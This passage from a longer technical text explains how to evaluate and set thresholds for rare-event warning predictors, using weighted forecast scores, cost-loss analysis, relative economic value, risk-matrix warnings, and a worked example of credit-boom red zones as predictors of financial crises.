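The squared term is the error of the forecast probability at one level *z*, and the integral adds up these errors over all levels, so lower scores are better. If the weight *w*(*z*) is 1 everywhere, the result is the ordinary CRPS. To concentrate on values above a threshold *r*, an analyst sets the weight to 1 from *r* upwards and to 0 below.

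Van Velthoven and colleagues illustrate the score with a forecast for a place where the record temperature is 40°C. The forecast is a bell curve with an average of 41°C and a standard deviation of 1°C. The top row below shows the scores with all the weight above 40°C, and the bottom row shows the scores for a forecaster who exaggerates by 3°C.

| Average of the forecast | Score if the temperature is 43°C | Score if it is 38°C |
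|---|---|---|
| 41°C | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| 44°C | 0.60 | 3.44 |

Exaggerating improves the score by 0.85 if the record is broken and worsens it by 2.84 if it isn't. A forecaster who believes the original forecast can't expect to gain by exaggerating, which makes the score what statisticians call proper. A score that counts only the cases with an extreme outcome is no longer proper because, as Lerch and colleagues explain, forecasters then do best by forecasting as if an extreme outcome were certain.

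In their simulation, the honest forecaster and the extremist also issued full probability distributions. On the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the better ordinary CRPS, 0.79 compared with 0.96. The twCRPS, computed over all cases with weight only on values in the top 5%, was 0.018 for the honest forecaster and 0.575 for the extremist. A third forecaster, who always issued the long-run distribution of outcomes, scored 0.019, so the honest forecaster's knowledge improved the score for those values by only 0.001.

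Taggart developed a similar score for forecasts that consist of a single number and aim at the average outcome. For a threshold *a*, each case contributes as follows:

- If the forecast and the outcome are both above *a*, the contribution is the ordinary squared error.
- If only the outcome is above *a*, it is the squared distance from *a* to the outcome.
- If only the forecast is above *a*, it is the squared error minus the squared distance from the outcome to *a*.
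- If both are below *a*, it is zero.

Taggart compared two forecasting systems on 10,000 simulated cases. The first had small errors at low values and large errors at high values, while the second had errors of a constant size. Their overall mean squared errors were 4.14 and 4.02, a difference small enough to be due to chance. With *a* set at 10, the part of the error from high values was 3.53 for the first system and 1.36 for the second.

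*The Jive Verification System and its Transformative Impact on Weather Forecasting Operations* (Loveday, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) reports a real difference of this kind at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology. The bureau's meteorologists believed they were improving on automated temperature forecasts in extreme heat, but ordinary squared error showed little difference. The bureau then used a weighted score for temperatures above the 97th percentile at each station. During the very hot summer of 2019–20, the meteorologists' forecasts were clearly better by this measure for the first three days ahead. At the shorter lead times they gained about a day, so their forecast made two days ahead, for example, was about as good as an automated one made a day ahead.

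A good weighted score can come from fewer false alarms rather than better warnings. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared AI forecasts of record heat in 2022 with those of ECMWF's physics-based system. Two days ahead, the AI model WeatherNext 2 had a twCRPS 20.8% better than ECMWF's, but its ordinary CRPS was 3.1% worse in the cases where a record fell. About 99% of its improvement in twCRPS came from cases without a record, in which it had given less probability to heat that did not occur. This is a real advantage, but it may not matter to someone who wants more records forecast in advance. It therefore makes sense to report the contributions of events and non-events to a score separately.

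These scoring rules weight high values of the outcome, not high values of the predictor's score. A yes-or-no event has only one level to predict, so the twCRPS reduces to the squared error of the forecast probability. The table of likelihood ratios is a more direct test here.

### Whether the skill at the top is real

A high event rate in the top band could be due to luck, especially if the band has few cases. If 50 of the top 100 cases are events, a 95% confidence interval for the event rate runs from about 40% to 60%. If 5 of the top 10 are events, it runs from about 24% to 76%. Both results are strong evidence of skill when the base rate is 2%, but the second is a poor basis for deciding how drastic the response to an alarm should be.

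The finding of no skill lower in the ranking is also uncertain. In the invented data, the intervals for the event rate run from 0.8% to 1.5% for the next 3,500 cases and from 0.9% to 1.5% for the bottom 6,000. The two rates could therefore differ somewhat without the difference showing up in this sample.

These intervals assume that the analyst chose the predictor and the bands before seeing the results. Suppose someone tests 20 useless, unrelated predictors where the base rate is 10%, and looks at the top 20 cases of each. A useless predictor will have two events there on average. The chance of five or more is only 4.3% for any one predictor, but about 59% for at least one of the 20. In that case, an analyst who reports only the best predictor will make its top cases look at least two and a half times as risky as average. Trying many cutoffs on one predictor, or several definitions of the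 event, creates the same kind of problem.

The simplest protection is to write down the predictor, the cutoffs and the definition of the event before looking at the outcomes. If the analyst has to test many predictors, requiring seven events in the top 20 instead of five reduces to about 5% the chance that any of the 20 useless predictors passes. The analyst can also choose the predictor and cutoff using one part of the data and count events in another part. A useless predictor chosen in the first part would still have only a 4.3% chance of five or more events among 20 new cases.

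If there are too few cases to set some aside, cross-validation can help. Kuk and colleagues repeatedly fitted their model to all but one patient, then predicted the result for the patient left out. They also warn that a plot of precision tends to be erratic at its extreme end when data are scarce, and recommend smoothing it before comparing models. For a predictor that is good only at the top, that end is the one that matters, so the smoothed curve also needs a confidence interval.

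Isotonic regression can choose the bands automatically. It finds the event rates that best fit the data under the rule that the rate can never fall as the score rises. Applied to the four invented bands, it would merge the lower two at 1.16%, because their rates are slightly out of order. Its estimate at the top can be badly wrong, because it gives the highest-scoring case a rate of 100% if that case happens to be an event. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, used a related method to turn single-number forecasts into probabilities. By the weighted scores of these probabilities, AI models were more informative about extremes than ECMWF's physics-based model in most settings. However, the team fitted and scored the probabilities on the same data, and Van Velthoven and colleagues caution that gains measured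 this way need testing on separate data before anyone can expect them in future forecasts.

Threshold-weighted scores can't make up for a lack of extreme cases. Lerch and colleagues simulated comparisons between a correct forecast distribution and an incorrect one, with only about five outcomes expected in the extreme range. Far out in the tail, tests based on weighted scores were much less likely to identify the correct forecast than a test based on an unweighted logarithmic score, which could also draw on differences between the two distributions in the middle.

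Cases that occur together provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases. Van Velthoven and colleagues had 5,129 cases of record heat on land in 2022, each a grid cell at a particular time. The temperature passed the old record by more than two standard deviations of the yearly extremes in only 28 of them, and some of these may have belonged to the same heatwave. If cases come in groups of *m* with a correlation of *ρ* within each group, *n* cases provide about as much evidence as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. If the top 100 invented cases came in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.5, they would be equivalent to about 18 independent cases, and the interval for their event rate would widen from 40–60% to roughly 29–71%.

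When splitting data, an analyst should keep all cases from the same event together. If some hours of a heatwave are used to choose a cutoff and others to test it, the test is not fully independent. An analyst comparing two forecasts should also account for correlation between cases close together in time. Lerch and colleagues describe tests that estimate how strongly the differences in score at nearby times are correlated and adjust the margin of error accordingly.

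The source of the outcome data can matter as much as the number of cases. Van Velthoven and colleagues also examined record heat in 2020 using two standard reconstructions of the weather. ERA5 had 7,754 cases of record heat and the other, from ECMWF's physics-based model, had 4,102, but only 2,548 cases were in both. When forecasts for the ERA5 cases were checked against ERA5 temperatures, the AI model GraphCast had a typical error of 1.4°C two days ahead, compared with 2.3°C for ECMWF's model. When the same forecasts were checked against the other reconstruction, GraphCast's error was still 1.4°C, but ECMWF's fell to 0.9°C. GraphCast's developers had trained it on ERA5, so each model had the smaller error when checked against the data more closely related to it. Van Velthoven and colleagues suggest using weather stations as an independent check.

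Even after these precautions, an event rate from a small band is likely to be too high if the analyst picked the band because its rate was high. A common correction is to shrink the estimate towards the base rate:

estimated rate = (events + *k* × base rate) / (cases + *k*)

This is the event rate that would result from adding *k* imaginary cases with an average risk. If the base rate is 2% and *k* is 10, 5 events in 10 cases give an estimate of 26%, while 50 events in 100 cases give 46%. The correction is larger when there are fewer cases. The right value of *k* depends on how often similar predictors have proved useless. Suppose the best of 20 predictors had 5 events in 20 cases, and the base rate is 10%. The estimate is then 17.5% with *k* = 20 and 12.5% with *k* = 100. If all 20 predictors were useless, the true rate would be 10%.

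## Setting the threshold from the costs of false alarms and misses

Once an analyst knows the event rate in each band of scores, the threshold depends on what it costs to act and how much loss acting would prevent. Meteorologists have studied this trade-off since at least the 1920s. Their cost-loss rule gives different thresholds to different users of the same forecast.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose that acting costs *C*, whether or not the event happens, and that an event causes a loss *L* if nobody has acted. Acting averts a share *e* of that loss, so a flood barrier that stops three quarters of the damage has an *e* of 0.75. If acting can itself do harm, that harm is part of *C*. When the event has probability *p*, the average expense is

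- *C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L* for acting, which is the price of the action plus the damage it fails to prevent
- *pL* for not acting

Acting is cheaper when *C* is less than *peL*, so the rule is to act when

*p* > *C*/(*eL*)

The right-hand side is the cost-loss ratio, the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would avert. An action that costs £3,000 and would save £100,000 is worth taking when the event's probability is above 3%.

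Some people find it easier to compare the two kinds of mistake. A false alarm wastes *C*, while a miss costs *eL* − *C* more than a hit would have. If a miss is *k* times as bad as a false alarm, it is worth acting when the probability is above 1/(1 + *k*). Someone who considers a miss three times as bad should therefore act above 25%.

The rule also has a likelihood-ratio form. If *t* is the probability at which acting becomes worthwhile and *b* is the base rate, a score justifies action when its likelihood ratio is above

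[*t*/(1 − *t*)] ÷ [*b*/(1 − *b*)]

In the invented data, the base-rate odds are 1 to 49. A cost-loss ratio of 0.3 corresponds to odds of 3 to 7, so the minimum likelihood ratio for acting is 49 × 3/7, or 21. The top 100 cases have a likelihood ratio of 49 and qualify, while the next 400 have a likelihood ratio of 5.4 and don't. Expressing the threshold as a likelihood ratio is useful when the base rate changes. If events became ten times rarer, the minimum would rise to about 214, and even the top 100 cases would no longer justify acting.

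Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* gives cost-loss ratios from studies of real decisions. They are 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for protecting orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel on aircraft, and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. At all of these ratios, action is justified even when the event is still unlikely.

### The cheapest threshold for the 10,000 cases

The next table gives the total cost over all 10,000 invented cases, in units of *L*, for an action that prevents the whole loss (*e* = 1). Each action costs *C*/*L* and each miss costs 1. For example, if *C*/*L* is 0.3, acting on the top 100 costs 180, with 30 for the actions and 150 for the misses.

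| *C*/*L* | Minimum likelihood ratio | Never act | Top 100 | Top 500 | Top 4,000 | Always act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21 | 200 | **180** | 260 | 1,270 | 3,000 |
| 0.05 | 2.6 | 200 | 155 | **135** | 270 | 500 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 200 | 152 | **120** | 150 | 200 |
| 0.01 | 0.49 | 200 | 151 | 115 | 110 | **100** |

The lowest-cost policy changes where the cost-loss ratio crosses the event rate of a band. When the ratio is above 50%, that policy is never to act. Between 10% and 50%, it is to act on the top 100 cases, and between about 1.2% and 10%, on the top 500. Below about 1.2%, it is to act on every case. Acting on the top 4,000 is not the best choice at any ratio, because the predictor has no skill below the top 500.

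The predictor doesn't help a user with a ratio of 0.01, who should act whatever the score is. Some real forecasts have the same limitation. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) reports that AI weather models provided little or no value at ratios below 0.01 for variables including rain and wind speed.

If the action with a *C*/*L* of 0.3 averts only half the loss, the threshold doubles to 60%, and no band reaches it. Acting on the top 100 would then cost 30 for the actions, 25 for the damage they fail to prevent and 150 for the misses. The total, 205, is more than the cost of never acting.

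### Relative economic value

Relative economic value measures how much of the possible saving a forecast delivers to a particular user:

*V* = (expense without a forecast − expense with the forecast) / (expense without a forecast − expense with a perfect forecast)

Without a forecast, the user chooses the cheaper of always acting and never acting. With a perfect forecast, the user acts only on the 200 events. A value of 1 means the forecast is as good as a perfect one, and a value below 0 means the user would do better to ignore it. If *α* is the cost-loss ratio, *H* the hit rate and *F* the false-alarm rate, then

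*V* = [min(*α*, *b*) − *αF*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *α*)*Hb* − *b*] / [min(*α*, *b*) − *αb*]

For the invented predictor, with the best threshold for each user, the values are:

| Cost-loss ratio | Expense without a forecast | Expense with the predictor | Expense with a perfect forecast | Relative value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 200 | 180 | 60 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 200 | 160 | 20 | 0.22 |
| 0.05 | 200 | 135 | 10 | 0.34 |
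| 0.02 | 200 | 120 | 4 | 0.41 |
| 0.015 | 150 | 117.5 | 3 | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 0 |

The value peaks when the cost-loss ratio equals the base rate, because always acting and never acting then cost the same and the base rate alone can't determine which is better. The formula then reduces to *H* − *F*, the Peirce skill score, which is 0.41 for an alarm on the top 500.

A given threshold helps only users whose cost-loss ratio lies between the event rate without an alarm and the alarm's precision. For the top 500, this range runs from about 1.2% to 18%. Users above the range shouldn't act even after an alarm, and users below it should act even without one. Probability forecasts help a wider range of users because each user can choose their own threshold. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), a single forecast one day ahead had value for ratios from about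 6% to 56%, while a set of many forecasts had value from 1% to 89%.

Averaging over users can hide how much a forecast is worth to some of them. Richardson examined forecasts, made five days ahead, of more than 20 millimetres of rain in a day. The base rate was 2%, as in the invented data. The highest relative value was around 0.6, but the Brier skill score was only 0.06. Richardson explains that the Brier skill score equals the overall value to a group of users whose ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Most of these users would have ratios far too high to benefit from forecasts of a rare event.

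The invented predictor has a Brier skill score of 0.13 if the probability it gives for each band is that band's event rate. *One Curve, Different Weights* (Baranovski, 2026) shows that, for accurate probabilities, this score is the average of *H* − *F* over probability thresholds from 0% to 100%. About three quarters of the 0.13 comes from thresholds between 10% and 50%, which are irrelevant to a fruit grower with a ratio of 3%.

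### What silence means

With an alarm on the top 500, silence lowers the probability of an event only from 2% to 1.16%. Silence multiplies the odds of an event by (1 − *H*)/(1 − *F*), which is 0.57 here. This factor can't be smaller than 1 − *H*, the share of events that the alarm misses, so with a hit rate of 45%, silence can't reduce the odds by more than 45%, even if there are no false alarms. To bring the probability down from 2% to 0.2%, the alarm would have to catch at least 90% of events.

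The lack of an alarm is therefore a poor reason to drop other precautions. Suppose a precaution costs 1% of the loss it prevents and someone has been taking it in every case. Over the 9,500 cases without an alarm, it costs 95 and prevents losses of 110. Dropping it in those cases would raise the total expense from 100 to 115.

The exceptions are precautions with a ratio between 1.16% and 2%, which are worthwhile at the base rate but not when there is no alarm. For a ratio of 1.5%, acting only on alarms would cut the total from 150 to 117.5. Above 2%, taking the precaution every time was already not worthwhile, and below 1.16%, it remains worthwhile even without an alarm.

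### Rules that never mention costs

Many published methods choose a threshold from the hit rate and false-alarm rate alone. Three common ones give three different answers on the invented data:

| Rule | Threshold it picks | Cost-loss ratios for which this is cheapest | How many times as bad as a false alarm a miss would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise hit rate minus false-alarm rate | Top 500 | 1.2% to 10% | 9 to 85 |
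| Minimise false-alarm rate divided by hit rate | Top 100 | 10% to 50% | 1 to 9 |
| Minimise the distance from the ROC curve to the top left corner | Top 4,000 | None | None |

The Peirce skill score, which medical statisticians call Youden's index, is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (2026) shows that maximising this score puts the threshold where the likelihood ratio equals 1. The rule therefore assumes that the cost-loss ratio equals the base rate, *b*. *Comparing two approaches for modelling the loss given default of credit cards* (2026) gives the equivalent assumption that a miss is (1 − *b*)/*b* times as bad as a false alarm. That factor is 49 in the invented data, and it would be 499 if events became ten times rarer, even if the harm from each mistake stayed the same.

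*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends the same rule for setting the threshold of an AI judge, a language model that labels the outputs of other models. The rule suits estimates of how common a behaviour is, because Youden's index measures how well the judge's labels preserve differences in frequency. It may not suit decisions about whether to block an output or shut down a system, because the ratio of the cost of a false alarm to the cost of a miss may be far from the one the rule assumes.

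Researchers on financial crises have often set the threshold by minimising the noise-to-signal ratio, which *On the Evaluation of Early Warning Models for Financial Crises* defines as the false-alarm rate divided by the hit rate. For a given base rate, this is the same as maximising precision, so missed events carry no penalty. If the highest-scoring case is an event, an alarm on that case alone gives a perfect ratio of zero. Sarlin and von Schweinitz (2017), in *Optimizing policymakers' loss functions in crisis prediction*, note that when crises are rare, the rule tends to pick such extreme thresholds and miss a large share of crises. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Short term prediction of extreme returns based on the recurrence interval analysis*, also object that it leaves the trade-off between misses and false alarms unclear.

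The corner rule does worst here because it lowers the threshold far into the range where the predictor has no skill. An alarm on the top 4,000 is 0.53 from the corner, compared with 0.55 for the top 500 and 0.75 for the top 100. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues, 2025) calls the threshold nearest the corner optimal. So does *From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026), a review of warnings of abrupt climate changes, even though it urges forecasters to weigh the costs and benefits of acting.

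### Preferences hidden in error rates

A rule can mention preferences and still disguise them. Alessi and Detken (2009), in *'Real Time' Early Warning Indicators for Costly Asset Price Boom/Bust Cycles*, ranked indicators for 18 rich countries by how well they served a policymaker with given preferences between missed crises and false alarms. In the form that Jiang and colleagues later used for extreme stock market moves, the policymaker minimises

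*θ*(1 − *H*) + (1 − *θ*)*F*

A *θ* of 0.5 gives the same threshold as Youden's index, so at a base rate of 2% it weights a miss 49 times as heavily as a false alarm, even though it looks neutral. At the same base rate, a *θ* of 0.8 weights a miss 196 times as heavily, not four times as it seems to. The probability threshold is then about 0.5%, so a policymaker using the invented predictor would act on every case.

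Sarlin, in *On policymakers' loss function and the evaluation of early warning systems*, proposed including the base rate explicitly. If *μ* is the weight on each missed crisis and 1 − *μ* the weight on each false alarm, the best probability threshold is then 1 − *μ*. Alessi and Detken (2014), in *On policymakers' loss functions and the evaluation of early warning systems*, replied that the results are too sensitive to small changes in the preference. Their objection holds in the invented data, where the best policy switches from the top 500 to always acting when *μ* rises from 0.985 to 0.99. But that step raises the relative harm of a miss from about 66 to 99 false alarms. Asking policymakers for this ratio directly makes it clear how large the change is. They can also compare the missed crises and false alarms at each threshold before choosing one.

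### Fixing the threshold in advance

An analyst who knows the costs of false alarms and misses can still go wrong by choosing the threshold that would have given the lowest total cost in past data. Sarlin and von Schweinitz simulated data in which the indicators were unrelated to the events. The best threshold in each sample still seemed to make the model useful, especially in small samples. The apparent benefit was 0.03 with 100 observations and 0.0018 with 10,000, although the true benefit was zero.

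They recommend setting the probability threshold from preferences alone, before estimating the model. In simulations with one informative indicator, fixed thresholds did better on new data on average, though in most settings the difference was not statistically significant. Fixed thresholds beat optimised ones only slightly more than half the time, but by larger margins than when they lost. Another advantage of a fixed threshold is that new alarms reflect a change in danger rather than a change in the threshold.

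This approach needs probabilities that match observed frequencies. *A plug-in energy-balance freezing module for transformer frost nowcasting without leaf-sensor inputs* (2026) uses isotonic regression on separate data to correct its frost probabilities, then advises protecting crops whenever the probability reaches the grower's cost-loss ratio. When there are few cases, shrinking the estimate towards the base rate can reverse the decision. If the cost-loss ratio is 0.3, five events in ten cases would justify acting on the raw estimate of 50%, but not after shrinkage lowers it to 26%.

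Published estimates of a warning's value often overstate what a threshold chosen in advance would achieve. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) reports the highest value any of its thresholds could have achieved at each cost-loss ratio, and notes that a threshold chosen beforehand might achieve less. CAWCR's *Cost/loss model and the relative value* says this can happen if conditions change or if the sample used to choose the threshold is too small.

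### When reviewers are scarce

Often the action is a review by a person, and the number of reviewers sets the threshold. A team that can review 300 of the invented cases should take the top 100 and 200 of the next 400, which would find about 70 events. Each further review would then have a 10% chance of finding an event, so hiring more reviewers is worthwhile if a review costs less than 10% of the loss that finding an event prevents.

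This stops being true after 500 reviews, when the chance falls to 1.16%. A team with time for 4,000 reviews would therefore waste most of its effort by doing them all, unless each one took very little effort, so it should treat its capacity only as an upper limit.

A fixed number of reviews also makes the threshold depend on the workload. If the number of cases doubled with the same mix of scores, 100 reviews would cover only half of the most dangerous band. On a quiet day, the same team would review cases that don't warrant it. Recording the event rate among the lowest-risk cases reviewed would show whether the team is too small or too large.

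The AUROC is suitable when nothing is known about how many cases a reviewer can check. Baranovski shows that it equals one half plus the average of *H* − *F* over every possible share of cases reviewed, from none to all, with each share weighted equally.

### Unknown and catastrophic losses

People rarely know their cost-loss ratio exactly. Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, looked for weather-dependent decisions with published cost functions and found none, perhaps because such information is commercially or politically sensitive. They instead made up plausible costs for protecting crops from frost, protecting people from heat and selling wind power. When they used these costs to compare an AI weather model with ECMWF's physics-based one, the better model could differ even between similar decisions. A forecast's general skill is therefore a poor substitute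 for even a rough estimate of the costs.

A rough estimate of how the avertable loss compares with the cost of acting is often enough to choose a threshold. With the invented predictor, the top 500 is the best threshold whenever the loss is between 10 and about 86 times the cost. Two advisers who put the loss at 15 and 60 times the cost would choose the same threshold, even though their estimates differ by a factor of four. A more precise estimate matters only if the plausible range includes a point where the best policy changes.

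The calculation can also include losses without a price, such as deaths or damage to trust. Richardson suggests asking the user to compare the certain outcome of paying for the action with a gamble between the best outcome and the worst. The threshold is the probability of the worst outcome at which the user finds the two equally acceptable. Someone who would accept a 2% chance of disaster to avoid the cost, but not a 5% chance, has a threshold between these figures. This method also allows for risk aversion, which leads people to act at lower probabilities than they would if they were only minimising average expense.

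Under the cost-loss rule, it may be best to act all the time when the potential loss is catastrophic. If the loss is 1,000 times the cost of acting, acting on all 10,000 cases costs the equivalent of 10 losses, while acting on only the top 500 costs 110.5, nearly all of it from misses. The absence of a warning could justify not acting only if it multiplied the odds of the event by less than about 0.05, which would require a hit rate above 95%. A predictor that is informative only at high scores can't lower the odds that much. Anyone facing such a loss therefore needs permanent protection and can use the predictor to decide where to add more. If acting on every case is impossible, the highest scores still show where to start.

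At the other extreme, an action that can only help needs no forecast. Du Plessis and colleagues point out that people should simply take it.

### Several warning levels

Most organisations can choose between mild and drastic responses. The cost-loss rule then applies to each step up, with the extra cost of the stronger response divided by the extra loss it would avert. Suppose that a factory can add three measures, one on top of another:

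| Measure | Extra cost, as a share of the loss | Extra share of the loss averted | Threshold | Where to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine checks | 0.2% | 20% | 1% | All cases |
| Close inspection | 2% | 40% | 5% | Top 500 |
| Shutdown | 12% | 40% | 30% | Top 100 |

Across the invented cases, the measures cost 42 and the remaining losses are 104, for a total of 146. With routine checks alone, the total would be 180. If the top 100 also received both stronger measures and everyone else received neither, it would be 154.

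Weather services also have to combine likelihood with severity, and many use a risk matrix, a grid that gives each combination of the two a warning level such as yellow, orange or red. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, found that common designs can produce absurd results. For example, the British Met Office's matrix assigns a yellow warning to some severe impacts in its lowest likelihood row, which has no stated minimum above zero. Taken literally, the matrix would keep a yellow warning in force permanently, although in practice forecasters require some real chance of the hazard.

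Another problem arises when the columns are separate categories. Suppose a yellow warning requires a 10% chance in at least one column. A forecast with a 9% chance each of moderate, severe and extreme weather produces no warning, even though it gives a 27% chance of at least moderate weather. A less alarming forecast, with an 11% chance of moderate weather and no chance of anything worse, produces a yellow warning.

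Taggart and Wilke solve this by nesting the categories as "moderate or worse", "severe or worse" and "extreme". The forecaster gives a probability for each category, and the warning is set to the highest level that any of these probabilities triggers. The warning level therefore never falls when a hazard becomes more likely or more severe. The lowest likelihood row never triggers a warning, which prevents permanent warnings.

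The thresholds can come from the relative harm of misses and false alarms. Taggart and Wilke's example is a fictitious town on a river:

| River height | Consequence | A miss compared with a false alarm | Probability threshold | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 3 metres | A causeway floods and traffic takes detours | Equally bad | 50% | Yellow |
| Above 4 metres | Low-lying areas flood and the primary school closes | 3 times as bad | 25% | Orange |
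| Above 6 metres | Floodwater isolates a third of the town | 4 times as bad | 20% | Red |

If the chances of exceeding the three heights are 45%, 30% and 22%, the town gets a red warning because of the danger of isolation, even though the chance of exceeding 3 metres is too low to justify a yellow warning for the detours alone.

The town can use the same thresholds to score the forecasters afterwards. At each level, a false alarm adds penalty points equal to the probability threshold, and a miss adds one minus the threshold. For red warnings these are 0.2 and 0.8, so a miss counts four times as much as a false alarm. The town also weights each level by its importance, in the example 1 for yellow, 3 for orange and 10 for red. Failing to issue any warning before a 6-metre flood would add 0.5 + 2.25 + 8, or 10.75 points. Forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting honest probabilities,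 since exaggerating them would add more expected points for false alarms than it would remove for misses.

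## A worked case: credit booms as a warning of financial crises

Hank Paulson, Tim Geithner and Ben Bernanke, who led the American response to the 2008 crisis, have all described financial crises as largely unpredictable. An older view, associated with the economists Hyman Minsky and Charles Kindleberger, is that crises follow booms in which people borrow heavily while asset prices soar. *Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) tested the older view on data from 42 countries from 1950 to 2016. Credit growth on its own was a weak predictor, but when credit and asset prices had both grown very fast, a crisis followed within three years about 40% of the time.

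### The red zone

Each case in the study is a country-year, such as Denmark in 2005. Crisis dates come from a chronology by the economists Baron, Verner and Xiong. In this chronology, a crisis begins when bank shares have fallen by more than 30% and banks are failing widely, or when a panic drains banks of short-term funding. A crisis began in 4% of country-years, and about 12% of country-years had one begin within the next three years.

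Greenwood and colleagues first tried credit growth alone, measured as the three-year change in private debt relative to GDP. An increase of one standard deviation raised the chance of a crisis within three years by only 5.3 percentage points, and credit growth explained just 2.5% of the variation in whether a crisis followed. They then sorted the country-years by credit growth and asset-price growth together. For business debt and share prices, a crisis followed within three years in these percentages of cases:

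| Growth in share prices | Lowest fifth of credit growth | Second fifth | Third fifth | Fourth fifth | Top fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 4.2% | 4.9% | 4.1% | 7.1% | 19.3% |
| Middle third | 3.5% | 5.3% | 8.0% | 9.5% | 19.4% |
| Top third | 11.5% | 9.3% | 11.1% | 19.3% | **45.3%** |

Greenwood and colleagues call the bottom right cell the red zone. A country enters it when, over three years, business debt has grown by more than 9% of GDP and share prices have risen by more than about 30% after inflation. They also define a household red zone, where household debt has grown by more than 7.6% of GDP and house prices have risen by more than about 13%. A crisis followed within three years in 37% of the household red zone cases. In normal times, when neither credit nor asset prices had grown unusually fast, the figure was about 7%.

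When business credit and share prices both grow fast, the risk of a crisis rises by more than the sum of their separate effects. Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2021), in *Internet Appendix for “Predictable Financial Crises”*, estimated that fast credit growth alone adds 13 percentage points to the risk and fast share price growth alone adds 7. Added to a starting risk of 6%, these would give 26%, but the actual risk is 45%. A possible reason is that credit can grow because businesses have good uses for it, whereas credit and asset prices soaring together suggest that lenders have become too willing to lend.

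*Predictable Financial Crises?* (Greenwood, 2024) gives the full counts for the business red zone. A crisis followed within three years in 34 of the 75 country-years in the zone and 117 of the 1,183 outside it. The likelihood ratio of a red-zone reading is therefore about 6. Being outside the zone lowers the risk only from 12% overall to 9.9%, so the absence of a warning offers little reassurance.

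### A slow alarm

Crises take time to develop after a country enters the red zone. For the business red zone, the chance of a crisis is 13% within one year, 27% within two, 45% within three and 48% within four. Severe recessions also take time to develop. GDP never shrank by 2% or more in the year after a business red-zone reading, but it did within four years in 40% of cases.

This delay gives governments time to act, but it also makes a correct alarm look wrong for years. The United States was in the household red zone from 2002 to 2006, before its crisis began in 2007. Greenwood and colleagues found that the household zone seemed less predictive just before the 2008 crisis, because alarms had accumulated in many countries and no crises had yet followed.

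### Combining two alarms

A policymaker can act when either sector is in its red zone or only when both are. Waiting for both avoids many false alarms but misses more crises. Greenwood and colleagues also tested a looser yellow zone, which requires credit growth in the top two fifths and price growth in the top two thirds.

| Alarm | Precision | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Average years from first alarm to crisis |
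|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business red zone | 45% (34 of 75) | 40% (20 of 50) | 11% | 2.9 |
| Household red zone | 37% (42 of 114) | 48% (21 of 44) | 16% | 3.7 |
| Either red zone | 36% (61 of 170) | 64% (32 of 50) | 21% | 3.6 |
| Both red zones | 79% (15 of 19) | 16% (7 of 44) | 3% | 3.0 |
| Either yellow zone | 20% (103 of 515) | 82% (41 of 50) | 59% | 6.3 |
| Both yellow zones | 35% (45 of 129) | 50% (22 of 44) | 22% | 3.5 |

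Precision is calculated over country-years with an alarm and the hit rate over crises, so a crisis that follows three years of alarms counts as only one hit. The false-alarm rate is the share of years without a new crisis that had an alarm in any of the three years before. This definition penalizes early warnings. Denmark was in the business red zone from 2005 to 2007 and had a crisis in 2008, but 2006 and 2007 count toward the false-alarm rate because the crisis had not yet begun.

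Acting when either sector is in the red zone is better than acting only when both are in the yellow zone. The precision and false-alarm rates are almost the same, but the hit rate is 64% instead of 50%. An extreme boom in one sector is apparently a better warning than moderate booms in both.

Splitting the alarms into groups that don't overlap shows where the information lies:

| State of the country | Country-years | Crisis within three years | Rate |
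|---|---|---|---|
| Both sectors red | 19 | 15 | 79% |
| Only business red | 56 | 19 | 34% |
| Only household red | 95 | 27 | 28% |
| Yellow in at least one sector, red in neither | 345 | 42 | 12% |

A country in the yellow zone but not in a red zone has about the same crisis risk as the average country-year. The yellow zone's 20% precision comes largely from the red-zone cases within it. Extending the alarm from red to yellow catches nine more crises but adds 345 country-years of alarms, or 38 for each extra crisis. The red zones produce about five country-years of alarms for each crisis they catch.

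The 79% for both sectors is based on only 19 alarms. If these were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from 57% to 91%. However, many came in consecutive years in the same country, such as Spain and Iceland from 2005 to 2007, and the 15 correct alarms preceded only seven crises. If the 19 alarms carry as much information as nine or ten independent ones, the interval widens to roughly 47–94%.

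Combining the two alarms' likelihood ratios gives another reason to believe that the true figure is high. When two alarms are unrelated both among events and among non-events, their likelihood ratios multiply. The ratio is 6.1 for the business zone and 4.3 for the household zone, which gives 26 for both together. With a base rate of 12%, that implies a risk of 78%, almost exactly what Greenwood and colleagues observed. If the two alarms always sounded together, the second would add no information, but they are only weakly related, with a correlation of 0.16.

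Conditions abroad also matter. In 2007 Germany was far from both red zones, but about a third of the countries in the sample were in each. A model that includes these shares puts Germany's risk of a crisis within three years at 37%, and Germany had one in 2008. Adding the shares to the two national alarms raises the variation explained from 11% to 19%. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because business red zones have spread across many countries only three times in recent decades (1983–89, 1997–99 and 2004–07). The estimate for Germany also comes from a model fitted to data that include the 2008 crises.

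### The policy possibility frontier

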